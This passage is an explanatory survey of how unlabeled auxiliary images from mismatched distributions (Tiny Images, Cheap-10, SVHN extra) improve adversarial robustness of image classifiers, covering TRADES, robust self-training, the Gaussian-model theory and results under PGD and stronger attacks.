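# Robustness gains from unlabeled data drawn from a different distribution

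## What does it mean for extra training images to come from a different distribution?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep assigning the right class after someone has deliberately made small changes to the picture. Training a robust classifier takes many more images than training an ordinary one, and labeling images by hand is slow and costly. Since 2019, researchers have therefore added large pools of unlabeled images to the training set, often with good results. These pools seldom match the images the classifier will be tested on, because they come from web searches, other datasets or image generators. Both theorists and experimenters have studied how much this mismatch matters and when extra images stop helping.

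### Small changes that fool a classifier

A digital color image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the values, computed to make a classifier err. The most common size limit in this literature, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps on the original scale, about 3% of its range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, but a person would still recognize the picture. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network without any defense that classified 96.4% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but none under attack within this limit.

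An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value separately. Some work instead uses an ℓ2 limit, which caps the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares) and so allows a large change to a few pixels.

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. The ideal measure of robustness counts an image as a failure if any permitted change at all would fool the classifier f. For a test image x with label y, the robust error is

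$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}(f) = \Pr\big[\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon \text{ and } f(x')\neq y\big].$$

Nobody can check every x′ for a large network, so experimenters run attacks within ε and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack they tried. This figure can be too high but not too low, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

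Certified accuracy errs in the other direction, because it counts only the test images for which a proof rules out any successful attack of a given size. Carmon and colleagues obtain such proofs by randomized smoothing, a method that classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image, takes the majority answer, and converts the size of the majority into a guaranteed ℓ2 radius. These guarantees are small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers ℓ∞ changes of only 2/255, because changing all 3,072 pixel values by that much produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.435.

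### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training as two nested optimization problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's inner problem and the trainer's outer one, first perturbing each batch of images to make the current network err, then updating the network on the perturbed images.

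For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point within the permitted range around the image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, moves every value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. In symbols, with step size α and Π for the pulling back,

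$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images at larger ε, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network reached 95.2% on them after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) explains this tension by splitting robust error into the ordinary error rate and the boundary error, which is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Either error can be high while the other is zero. Suppose that the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and that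 the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error.

Their training loss, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the form that Carmon and colleagues use, with p(·|x) for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes,

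$$L_{\text{robust}}(x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The first term rewards the correct label. The second penalizes any change in the prediction between the image and its worst permitted neighbor. This change is measured by D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

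Zhang and colleagues remarked that unlabeled images could help to estimate the second term, because it does not contain the label y. This observation led to the use of such images in robust training. The first term still needs a label, so robust self-training uses an ordinary classifier's guess.

### Why a weak attack flatters a classifier

Reported robust accuracy depends as much on the attack as on the classifier. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, all at the same ε. Zhang and colleagues' main TRADES network scored 81.2% under their configuration of the Carlini–Wagner attack and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. They also listed five earlier defenses whose accuracy later attacks had reduced to between 0% and 15%.

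PGD can fail because of its fixed step size and the usual loss, as Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to one class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so an overconfident network looks robust. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the raw scores of a published CIFAR-10 defense by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions.

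AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the last, Square Attack, needs no gradients. AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 published classifiers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two of them, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

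The early papers on auxiliary images measured robustness with PGD and similar attacks, so their results depend on how strong those attacks were. Carmon and colleagues noted that one pre-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.9% under PGD with a thousand restarts, though on only a tenth of the test images. That 4.5-point drop is as large as some of the improvements at issue, so comparisons between two classifiers are meaningful only when both have faced the same attack at the same ε.

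### The image collections

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels and in color, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. It is a hand-labeled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79,302,017 pictures. The collection's makers typed keywords into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels. The keywords are unreliable as labels, and most of the pictures belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Still, because of the shared origin, the collection is a closer source of extra images for CIFAR-10 than most practitioners could expect to find for their own data.

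The other standard benchmark is SVHN, a set of house-number photographs from street-level imagery in which the task is to name the digit. SVHN has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of about 531,000. Researchers can remove the labels from the extra set to simulate unlabeled data, then restore them to measure how much the labels would have helped. But the extra images are easier than the core ones, so even here the two sets have slightly different distributions.

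### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how much data robust classification needs in a model simple enough to solve on paper. The model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An "image" x is a list of d numbers drawn from the normal distribution N(yμ, σ²I), so it equals its class center, μ or −μ, plus independent noise of standard deviation σ on every number. The center has length √d, so a typical coordinate of μ has size about 1, while σ is of order d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier must combine many coordinates to succeed. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, chooses a list of weights w and predicts the sign of the sum w·x. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight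 lowers that sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

In this model, a single labeled example is enough for ordinary learning, since setting w = yx gives a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. Robust learning takes about ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for ε up to 1/4, averaging a constant times that many brings the robust error down to 1%. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples the expected robust error stays near one half, no better than always giving the same answer. After averaging n examples, each weight contains noise of size about σ/√n, so the attacker can subtract roughly ε·d·σ/√n from the signal w·μ, which is about d. The signal exceeds this loss once n exceeds ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

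The gap does not appear for every data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues built a second model, with coordinates of +1 or −1, in which rounding each coordinate undoes the attack and one example is again enough. They linked this to the relative ease of robust training on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white. The gap did appear on color photographs. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, compared with about 87% standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy leveled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Both results suggest a shortage of data, and neither depends on the Gaussian assumption, which does not hold for photographs.

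### Ways for auxiliary images to differ

The target distribution is the one that supplies the test images and their labels, and the auxiliary images are the extra unlabeled ones. The first theorems on unlabeled data assumed that the auxiliary images also came from the target distribution. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* that this is hard to arrange in practice, because anyone who wanted more images like those in CIFAR-10 would have to match their lighting and backgrounds. A mismatch is any difference between the target distribution and the one the auxiliary images come from. Mismatches vary in kind as well as in size, and the kind affects what an auxiliary image can contribute.

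A pool may contain irrelevant images alongside useful ones. Carmon and colleagues created such pools by mixing random images from 80 Million Tiny Images into their auxiliary set, lowering the fraction of relevant images, α, to as little as one half. In the Gaussian model, they represented an irrelevant image as noise centered at zero, with no information about its class.

The extra images may also all show the right classes but picture them differently. Deng and colleagues searched Bing with a small number of keywords and within hours collected 500,000 images of the CIFAR-10 categories, a set they named Cheap-10. The trucks in such a set are still trucks, but the framing, background and style of photograph may have changed. In the Gaussian model, this corresponds to moving the two class centers, and Deng and colleagues proved that a limited movement is harmless. Corrupting images gives more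 control over the mismatch. For SVHN, the same group added noise to the unlabeled digits, which let them increase the mismatch gradually without changing the content.

The auxiliary classes may also be disjoint from the target's. For example, if SVHN's house numbers were added to the training of a CIFAR-10 classifier, none would belong to its classes, which are all animals and vehicles. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this semantic shift, where the meaning of the images changes, from covariate shift, where only their appearance does. The survey applies the distinction to inputs that a classifier meets after training, but it is just as useful for auxiliary images. A good classifier may label a noisy 7 correctly, but any CIFAR-10 label for a house number is wrong. The house number could still contribute to training through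 the second TRADES term, which only penalizes changes in the prediction under perturbation.

Generated images are the newest source. A generative model learns from existing pictures and produces as many new ones as its user wants, usually by passing random numbers through a neural network. A user who asks for frogs should get frogs, so the classes match. The distributions still differ because the model imitates real pictures imperfectly. It may produce some kinds of frog too often, omit others, and leave visual artifacts that no camera would.

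Real pools of extra images usually differ from the original training data in more than one way. Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 tiny images for their similarity to CIFAR-10, but many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal. The pool therefore contained irrelevant images, and even the relevant ones had been chosen by an automatic filter rather than by the people who labeled CIFAR-10.

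### The difference from domain adaptation

Unsupervised domain adaptation also combines labeled images from one distribution with unlabeled images from another, but it tests the classifier on the unlabeled distribution. For example, in *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, presented in February 2026, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo took a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, adapted it to unlabeled images they had degraded with noise, blur and color changes, and measured its accuracy on degraded test images. At the strongest degradation, standard accuracy was 64.2% and robust accuracy under PGD was 33.2%, compared with 88.2% and 46.4% with no degradation.

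With auxiliary images, by contrast, the labeled and test images come from the same distribution, and only the unlabeled images come from a different one. The term "target" can be confusing because papers on domain adaptation use it for the distribution of the unlabeled images, whereas the target distribution as defined above is that of the labeled images.

When the labeled images already come from the test distribution, the auxiliary images are optional, since a classifier can be trained on the labeled set alone. That labeled-only classifier is therefore the natural baseline, and the mismatch is too large when adding the auxiliary images leaves robust accuracy below it. By contrast, an engineer adapting a classifier to foggy roads has to use the unlabeled foggy images because they are the only evidence of what the test images will look like.

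## Why would images without labels help, and how are they used?

In ordinary classification, extra unlabeled images add little to a good classifier trained only on labeled images. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues trained such a classifier to 96.0% standard accuracy, and adding 500,000 pseudo-labeled images raised this only to 96.4%. Accuracy under adversarial attack has much more room for improvement. Most errors under attack occur because a small change to the image changes the prediction, and a network can learn to keep its prediction stable around an image whether or not the image is labeled.

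### The part of robust error that needs no labels

In the split that Zhang and colleagues introduced, boundary error still depends on labels, since it counts only images that the classifier gets right. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, removed this dependence by counting every image whose prediction an attacker can change, whether the prediction was right or wrong:

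$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}(f) \;\le\; \Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big] \;+\; \Pr\big[\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon \text{ and } f(x')\neq f(x)\big].$$

Robust error is at most the sum of two losses. The classification loss is the probability that the network misclassifies the unaltered image, and the smoothness loss is the probability that an attacker can change the network's answer. The bound holds because every robust failure involves an image that the network either already got wrong or got right until the attack. The sum can exceed the robust error because an image that is both misclassified and unstable counts twice. Unlabeled images are enough to estimate the smoothness loss, since the experimenter only has to attack each image and check whether the predicted class changes.

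On test images, the smoothness loss is the larger part of robust error. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 87% of unaltered test images right and 46% under attack. It therefore misclassified 13% without any attack, and the attack changed its predictions from right to wrong on another 41%. On its own training images, its robust accuracy was close to 100%. The network had become stable around the images it trained on, but this stability did not carry over to new ones. Adding images to the training set gives it more places to become stable. When Carmon and colleagues trained networks on labeled images alone, robust accuracy on test images fell toward the end of training, even as standard accuracy slowly improved. When they added 500,000 auxiliary images, robust accuracy did not decline.

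Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, turned the split into a theorem about learning from a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n labeled examples,

$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}(f) \;\le\; \text{smoothness loss} \;+\; \widehat{\text{err}}(f) \;+\; \text{Rad}(\mathcal F) \;+\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

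Here $\widehat{\text{err}}(f)$ is the ordinary error on the labeled examples, and Rad(𝓕) measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers by how well its members could fit random labels. Everything after the smoothness loss is a standard guarantee for ordinary classification, so labels are needed only for what they would be needed for without an attacker. For large neural networks, Rad(𝓕) is usually too big for the bound to give a useful number, so the theorem mainly shows where labels are needed.

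### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues built their training method, robust self-training, on this division of labor. They first train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, with no attacks during training. They then run it on every auxiliary image and record its answer as that image's pseudo-label, which stays fixed from then on. Finally, they train a new network on both sets of images with a robust loss:

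$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{robust}}(x_i,y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\text{robust}}(\tilde x_i,\tilde y_i).$$

The labeled pairs are (x, y), the auxiliary images with their pseudo-labels are (x̃, ỹ), and w sets how much each auxiliary image counts. The robust loss is TRADES, with a weight β of 6 on its stability term and ten PGD steps to find each perturbation.

The ordinary classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels does not need to be robust, because it only processes unaltered images. Robust training would lower its standard accuracy and make its labels less accurate. The final network learns to match the ordinary classifier's predictions and to keep them when images are perturbed. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) offers the same intuition, attributing the gains to mimicking the ordinary classifier on more of the data distribution while also training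 for robustness.

The weight w lets the labeled images count for more, which makes sense if the auxiliary images come from a different distribution or have less accurate labels. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues set w by filling each training batch with 128 labeled and 128 auxiliary images. Because the auxiliary set was ten times larger, this amounts to w = 0.1. Over the whole run, training used each labeled image about 100 times and each auxiliary image about 10 times. On SVHN, where all the extra images are house numbers, they set w = 1 and drew every batch from a single pool.

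In their web-image experiments, Uesato and colleagues also gave the two sets equal total weight. Each batch held 512 labeled and 4,096 auxiliary images, but they averaged the loss within each group before adding the two averages. They suspected that wrong labels did little harm but that a shift in distribution did, so they wanted training to concentrate on images from the target distribution. The method has changed little since. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes the same steps for both web and generated images, with a tunable share of the weight on the labeled images. When that share is 1, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

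### Fixed targets and online targets

Stability needs no labels, so pseudo-labels might be unnecessary. Uesato and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of training on an unlabeled image. Their fixed-target variant is almost the same as robust self-training. An ordinary classifier labels the image once, and the network learns to predict that label on the perturbed copy. The main difference is that this variant uses the loss of Mądry and colleagues instead of TRADES. Their online-target variant uses no pseudo-labels. At each step, the network learns to match its prediction on the perturbed image to its current prediction on the unaltered one, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them as the loss.

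Online targets carry a risk of collapse, because a network that gives every class the same probability on every image is perfectly stable. When Uesato and colleagues let training adjust the target as well as the prediction on the perturbed image, the network learned to output uniform probabilities on the unlabeled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance even without an attack. Treating the target as a constant during each update prevented the collapse. Carmon and colleagues trained a similar loss without that precaution and did not report a collapse, so the problem may depend on other training choices. Uniform predictions may still suit images that show none of the target classes.

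Uesato and colleagues compared the variants by keeping the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and removing those of up to 32,000 others, so the labeled and unlabeled images came from the same distribution. With all 32,000 unlabeled images, online targets raised robust accuracy by at least 12.9 points over training on the 4,000 labeled images alone. Fixed targets did clearly better than online targets on CIFAR-10 and about equally well on SVHN. Combining the two losses did best, reaching 54.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.5% without the unlabeled images and 55.5% when all 36,000 images had their true labels. The unlabeled images therefore provided 21.6 of the 23 points that the same images added with labels.

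Carmon and colleagues found a larger gap between the two approaches when they used web images. Applying only the stability term of TRADES to their 500,000 auxiliary images gave 56.5% robust accuracy, barely above the 55.4% of a published TRADES network trained on labeled images alone. Robust self-training on the same images reached 62.5%. They suggest that accurate pseudo-labels give the network a direct signal, and note that a robust network never becomes accurate enough on unaltered images to learn well from its own predictions. Stability training needs something to keep the predictions accurate, and fixed pseudo-labels do this well.

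### Why wrong pseudo-labels can be harmless

The effect of wrong pseudo-labels can be calculated in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. In this model, an image with label y is its class center plus noise, x = yμ + z. Carmon and colleagues set the size of the noise in each of the d coordinates to σ = (n₀d)^(1/4). With this much noise, n₀ labeled examples are enough to bring the standard error below one third, but far too few for robustness when d is large.

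Self-training in this model takes two averages. The average of yx over the labeled examples gives the weights of an intermediate classifier, which assigns a pseudo-label ỹ to each of ñ unlabeled examples. The average of ỹx̃ over those examples gives the final weights. Substituting x̃ = yμ + z into this average yields

$$\hat\theta_{\text{final}} \;=\; \gamma\,\mu \;+\; \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i z_i, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i y_i.$$

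A correct pseudo-label adds +1 to the sum in γ and a wrong one adds −1, so γ equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong pseudo-labels. If a third of them are wrong, γ is one third. The signal is then a third of its full length, but it still points along μ. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by the same positive number changes none of its predictions, with or without an attack, so the signal's length does not matter. Pseudo-labels therefore lead toward the best classifier whenever more than half of them are correct.

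Training needs more images when some labels are wrong. The noise in each weight is about σ/√ñ, so its ratio to the signal is proportional to 1/(γ√ñ). Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of images needed to reach the same ratio.

The pseudo-labels depend on the noise, which complicates the analysis. An example receives the label +1 partly because its own noise leans toward the intermediate classifier's weights, so the noise in that direction does not average away. Carmon and colleagues rotated the coordinates so that the first axis lies along those weights. The noise along the other d − 1 axes is independent of the pseudo-labels and averages away as ñ grows. Along the first axis, an error of order σ may remain however many images there are. Relative to the signal's length, this error is of order (n₀/d)^(1/4), which is negligible when d is much larger than n₀.

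They proved that with n₀ labeled examples, and d large enough, the expected robust error is at most 0.1% once

$$\tilde n \;\ge\; 288\, n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

Their matching guarantee for fully labeled data has the same form with 4 in place of 288, so going without labels multiplies the number of images in the guarantee by 72, however large d is. Of that 72, a factor of 36 comes from a cautious step in the proof that allows γ to be as low as 1/6, where 5 in 12 pseudo-labels are wrong.

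Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result that needs only one labeled example and a number of unlabeled ones proportional to ε²√d. Zhai and colleagues reached robustness without pseudo-labels. Their method finds the direction in which the unlabeled points spread out most, which is close to the line through the two class centers, and then uses one labeled example to decide which end belongs to which class. It needs on the order of d unlabeled examples, more than self-training does. In all three proofs, the unlabeled examples come from exactly the same distribution as the test examples, whereas an irrelevant image would add noise and no signal.

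### Experiments with wrong labels

Photographs are not Gaussian, so the claim that wrong labels matter little has to be tested on them separately. Uesato and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, producing labelers with error rates from 7% to 48%. Each one labeled 16,000 other CIFAR-10 images, and a robust network then trained on these together with 4,000 correctly labeled ones. Robust accuracy was nearly flat for error rates between 7% and 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points above the best method that used no unlabeled images. When they replaced labels with random wrong ones instead, the advantage at the highest error rate was 8.0 points. A real classifier's mistakes probably do more harm because they follow patterns that a network can learn.

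Standard training on the same pseudo-labels was much more sensitive to labeler errors. Its standard accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for each additional point of labeler error. Uesato and colleagues concluded that the unlabeled images help mainly through the smoothness loss, to which a wrongly labeled image can still contribute.

Carmon and colleagues used SVHN's extra images to measure the value of true labels. The table compares three networks under the same PGD attack, with ε = 4/255.

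| Training images | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| 73,000 labeled and 531,000 pseudo-labeled | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| 604,000 labeled | 86.4% | 97.5% |

The extra images added 10.7 points of robust accuracy without their labels, and the labels added only 0.4 more. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 followed the same pattern, rising from 65.0% without the extra images to 69.7% with them unlabeled and 70.0% with them labeled. However, the images were easy to label, and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The SVHN result shows that a good classifier's labels can replace human ones, but not that poor labels are harmless.

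There is also evidence that poor labels do harm. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) started from 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and a small network whose pseudo-labels were only about 73% correct. It then trained two networks together on labeled and unlabeled images, each learning partly from adversarial examples made against the other. This raised pseudo-label accuracy to between 80% and 90%, and both standard and robust accuracy improved markedly. The paper concluded that label quality is the bottleneck of the approach.

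The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An error rate of 27% is just outside the range in which Uesato and colleagues found a flat curve. Zhang, Han and colleagues also gave the stability term of TRADES a weight of 1, while Carmon and colleagues used 6, and the lower weight makes the labels matter more. Their labeler was also far less accurate than one trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, at least on images like those in CIFAR-10.

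### Stability where the test images lie

A labeler that is 96% accurate on the target distribution may do worse on images from elsewhere. *C-Score* (2026), a study of ordinary training with pseudo-labels, warns that a model's confidence may no longer reliably indicate label quality when the unlabeled images come from a different distribution. Mismatch is therefore likely to produce more wrong labels. The experiments above suggest that robust training can tolerate a fair number of them, but the mislabeled images in Uesato and colleagues' experiment were still from CIFAR-10.

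The smoothness loss in the theorem of Zhai and colleagues is an average over the target distribution. Training on auxiliary images lowers its average over a different distribution, so the theorem does not guarantee that stability around a web photograph of a truck extends to the trucks in the test set. Similarly, if the auxiliary class centers in the Gaussian model lie at ν and −ν instead of μ and −μ, the final weights approach a multiple of ν. Adding images removes the noise around ν but does not bring the weights closer to μ.

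## How much robustness did web images add to CIFAR-10 classifiers?

In 2019, two groups added photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images to the CIFAR-10 training set, and both set records for robust accuracy. Most theorems that year assumed that the auxiliary images came from the target distribution, although Carmon and colleagues also analyzed a pool in which some images were irrelevant. The reported gains over the best network trained only on labeled images ranged from less than 1 point to about 7. Most of that spread comes from differences in attacks, networks and baselines. In later experiments at ε = 8/255, networks trained with the extra images had robust accuracy about 6 to 9 points higher than networks of the same design trained without them.

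### Half a million tiny images

Carmon and colleagues applied robust self-training to the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 auxiliary images that a classifier had picked from Tiny Images for their resemblance to CIFAR-10. They trained a Wide ResNet 28-10, a common image network. The first number is its depth in layers, and the second is a multiplier for its width. For comparison, they attacked networks that other groups had released, including the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues, a slightly larger Wide ResNet 34-10.

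| Training | Lowest accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner attack | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, labeled images only | 45.8% | 47.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES, labeled images only | 55.4% | 65.0% | 84.9% |
| Robust self-training with 500,000 auxiliary images | 62.5% | 64.9% | 89.7% |

Compared with TRADES, robust accuracy rose by 7.1 points and standard accuracy by 4.8. Raising the weight β in TRADES increases robust accuracy but lowers standard accuracy, while the auxiliary images improved both. Three training runs differed by only about 0.1 point on either measure.

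Carmon and colleagues tuned their PGD attack against their own network, trying different step sizes and numbers of steps and random restarts, and settled on 40 steps with five restarts. Any bias from this tuning would favor the TRADES network, since they did not tune the attack against it. Using 20 restarts lowered their network's accuracy only to 62.3%. Their network also outperformed the TRADES one at other perturbation sizes, from about 2/255 to 10/255.

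The Carlini–Wagner column shows no advantage. Carmon and colleagues ran that attack on only 1,000 test images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The attack was also weak against the TRADES network, which classified 65.0% of the images correctly under it but only 55.4% under PGD. Equal scores under an attack that misses so many vulnerable images are weak evidence about which network is more robust.

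Web images also helped when far fewer than 50,000 labels were available. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from most of CIFAR-10, trained the labeler on the remainder, and used it to label everything else, including the 500,000 web images. With 8,000 labels, the final network matched the best networks trained on all 50,000 labels without web images. With 2,000, its robust accuracy was about 2 points lower. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works with few labels, because the classifier that picked the web images was trained on all 50,000.

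### Gains that a better attack cannot undo

To raise certified accuracy, which stronger attacks cannot lower, Carmon and colleagues replaced the PGD step in the stability term of TRADES with random noise. They trained the network to give the same prediction for an image and for a copy with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.25 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale) added to every pixel value. They then used randomized smoothing to derive a guarantee from this stability.

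Adding web images to the training data raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. At other radii, certified accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points. The baseline was a network of the same design, trained the same way on labeled images alone. The network with web images trained for 156,000 steps and the baseline for 19,500, but training the baseline two or four times as long did not improve its certified accuracy, so the extra steps do not explain the difference.

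The same network was about 10 points better than the best earlier result from randomized smoothing. Roughly half of that gain came from the baseline, which used a larger network, different training settings and a different loss from the earlier work. Comparing only the published records would therefore make the effect of the web images look about twice as large as it was.

### Photographs from a search engine

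Tiny Images shares its origin with CIFAR-10. To experiment with images that lack this connection, Deng and colleagues used Cheap-10, a set of 500,000 uncurated images they collected through Bing keyword searches.

An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the Cheap-10 keywords on 68% of the images. A classifier trained on CINIC-10, a set of about 260,000 ImageNet photographs of similar objects, agreed on 75%. A disagreement can mean that the search returned the wrong kind of picture or that the classifier failed on an unfamiliar photograph, so 68% is only a rough measure of pseudo-label quality. If every disagreement were a labeling error, the error rate would be 32%, above the 7% to 23% range in which Uesato and colleagues had found that wrong labels barely mattered.

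Deng and colleagues then followed the recipe of Carmon and colleagues, using the same network design and the TRADES loss and drawing half of each batch from the auxiliary set. Their network reached 58.8% (±0.4 points) robust accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 8/255. This is 3.4 points above the published TRADES network and 3.7 below the network trained with Tiny Images, so the search-engine photographs provided about half the gain that Tiny Images did. The two auxiliary sets were the same size, which suggests that image content accounts for the difference, although the two groups did not run identical attacks.

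Cheap-10 also raised robust accuracy when the labeled and test images came from CINIC-10, and it consistently raised the certified accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The gains were therefore not limited to one benchmark or one measure of robustness.

Labeled images from another dataset gave a gain of similar size. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network adversarially on ImageNet and then reached 57.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is the classifier whose accuracy fell 4.5 points under PGD with a thousand restarts. It differs from robust self-training in both its images and its training method, so its score does not show how much the labels contributed.

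### A gain that nearly disappeared

Uesato and colleagues drew 200,000 auxiliary images from Tiny Images, after finding that 500,000 made their results worse. They trained with the combination of fixed and online targets that had done best in their earlier experiments. Their network had 34 layers, like the TRADES network, but was a little narrower. Under a 20-step attack, it scored 62.18% and TRADES scored 57.11%, a gain of 5.07 points. Under the MultiTargeted attack, the scores were 53.35% and 52.58%, a gain of 0.77 points, or 77 of the 10,000 test images.

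A classifier predicts the class with the highest score. An ordinary PGD attack reduces the correct class's lead over whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so it can spend all its steps moving toward one wrong class when another would have been easier to reach. MultiTargeted runs a separate attack toward each wrong class and keeps the most damaging result. Uesato and colleagues gave it 200 steps and 20 random restarts per class, or 36,000 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image. Their best network, trained with the same 200,000 images, correctly classified 63.65% of the test images under the 20-step attack, 61.10% under ordinary PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted.

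Taken alone, these numbers suggest that the web images mostly taught networks to resist weak attacks. That would also undermine the results of Carmon and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues, since neither group used an attack like MultiTargeted. Carmon and colleagues had tuned the steps and restarts of PGD, but that would not have revealed the problem.

### The same comparison under stronger attacks

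Later tests did not support this suspicion. AutoAttack's public leaderboard listed the released network of Carmon and colleagues at 59.53% robust accuracy, about 3 points below the 62.5% in their paper. In late 2020 this was still the best published score on CIFAR-10. The best network trained without extra images scored 53.74%, even though it was wider and deeper.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) made a more controlled comparison in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained Wide ResNet 28-10 networks with several losses, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with the addition of the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had selected. They attacked every network twice, first with 40-step PGD and then with a much stronger combination of attacks that included MultiTargeted and two attacks from AutoAttack.

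| Training method | Gain under 40-step PGD | Labeled images only, strong attacks | With 500,000 auxiliary images, strong attacks | Gain under strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 7.6 points | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.6 points |
| TRADES | 7.3 points | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.5 points |
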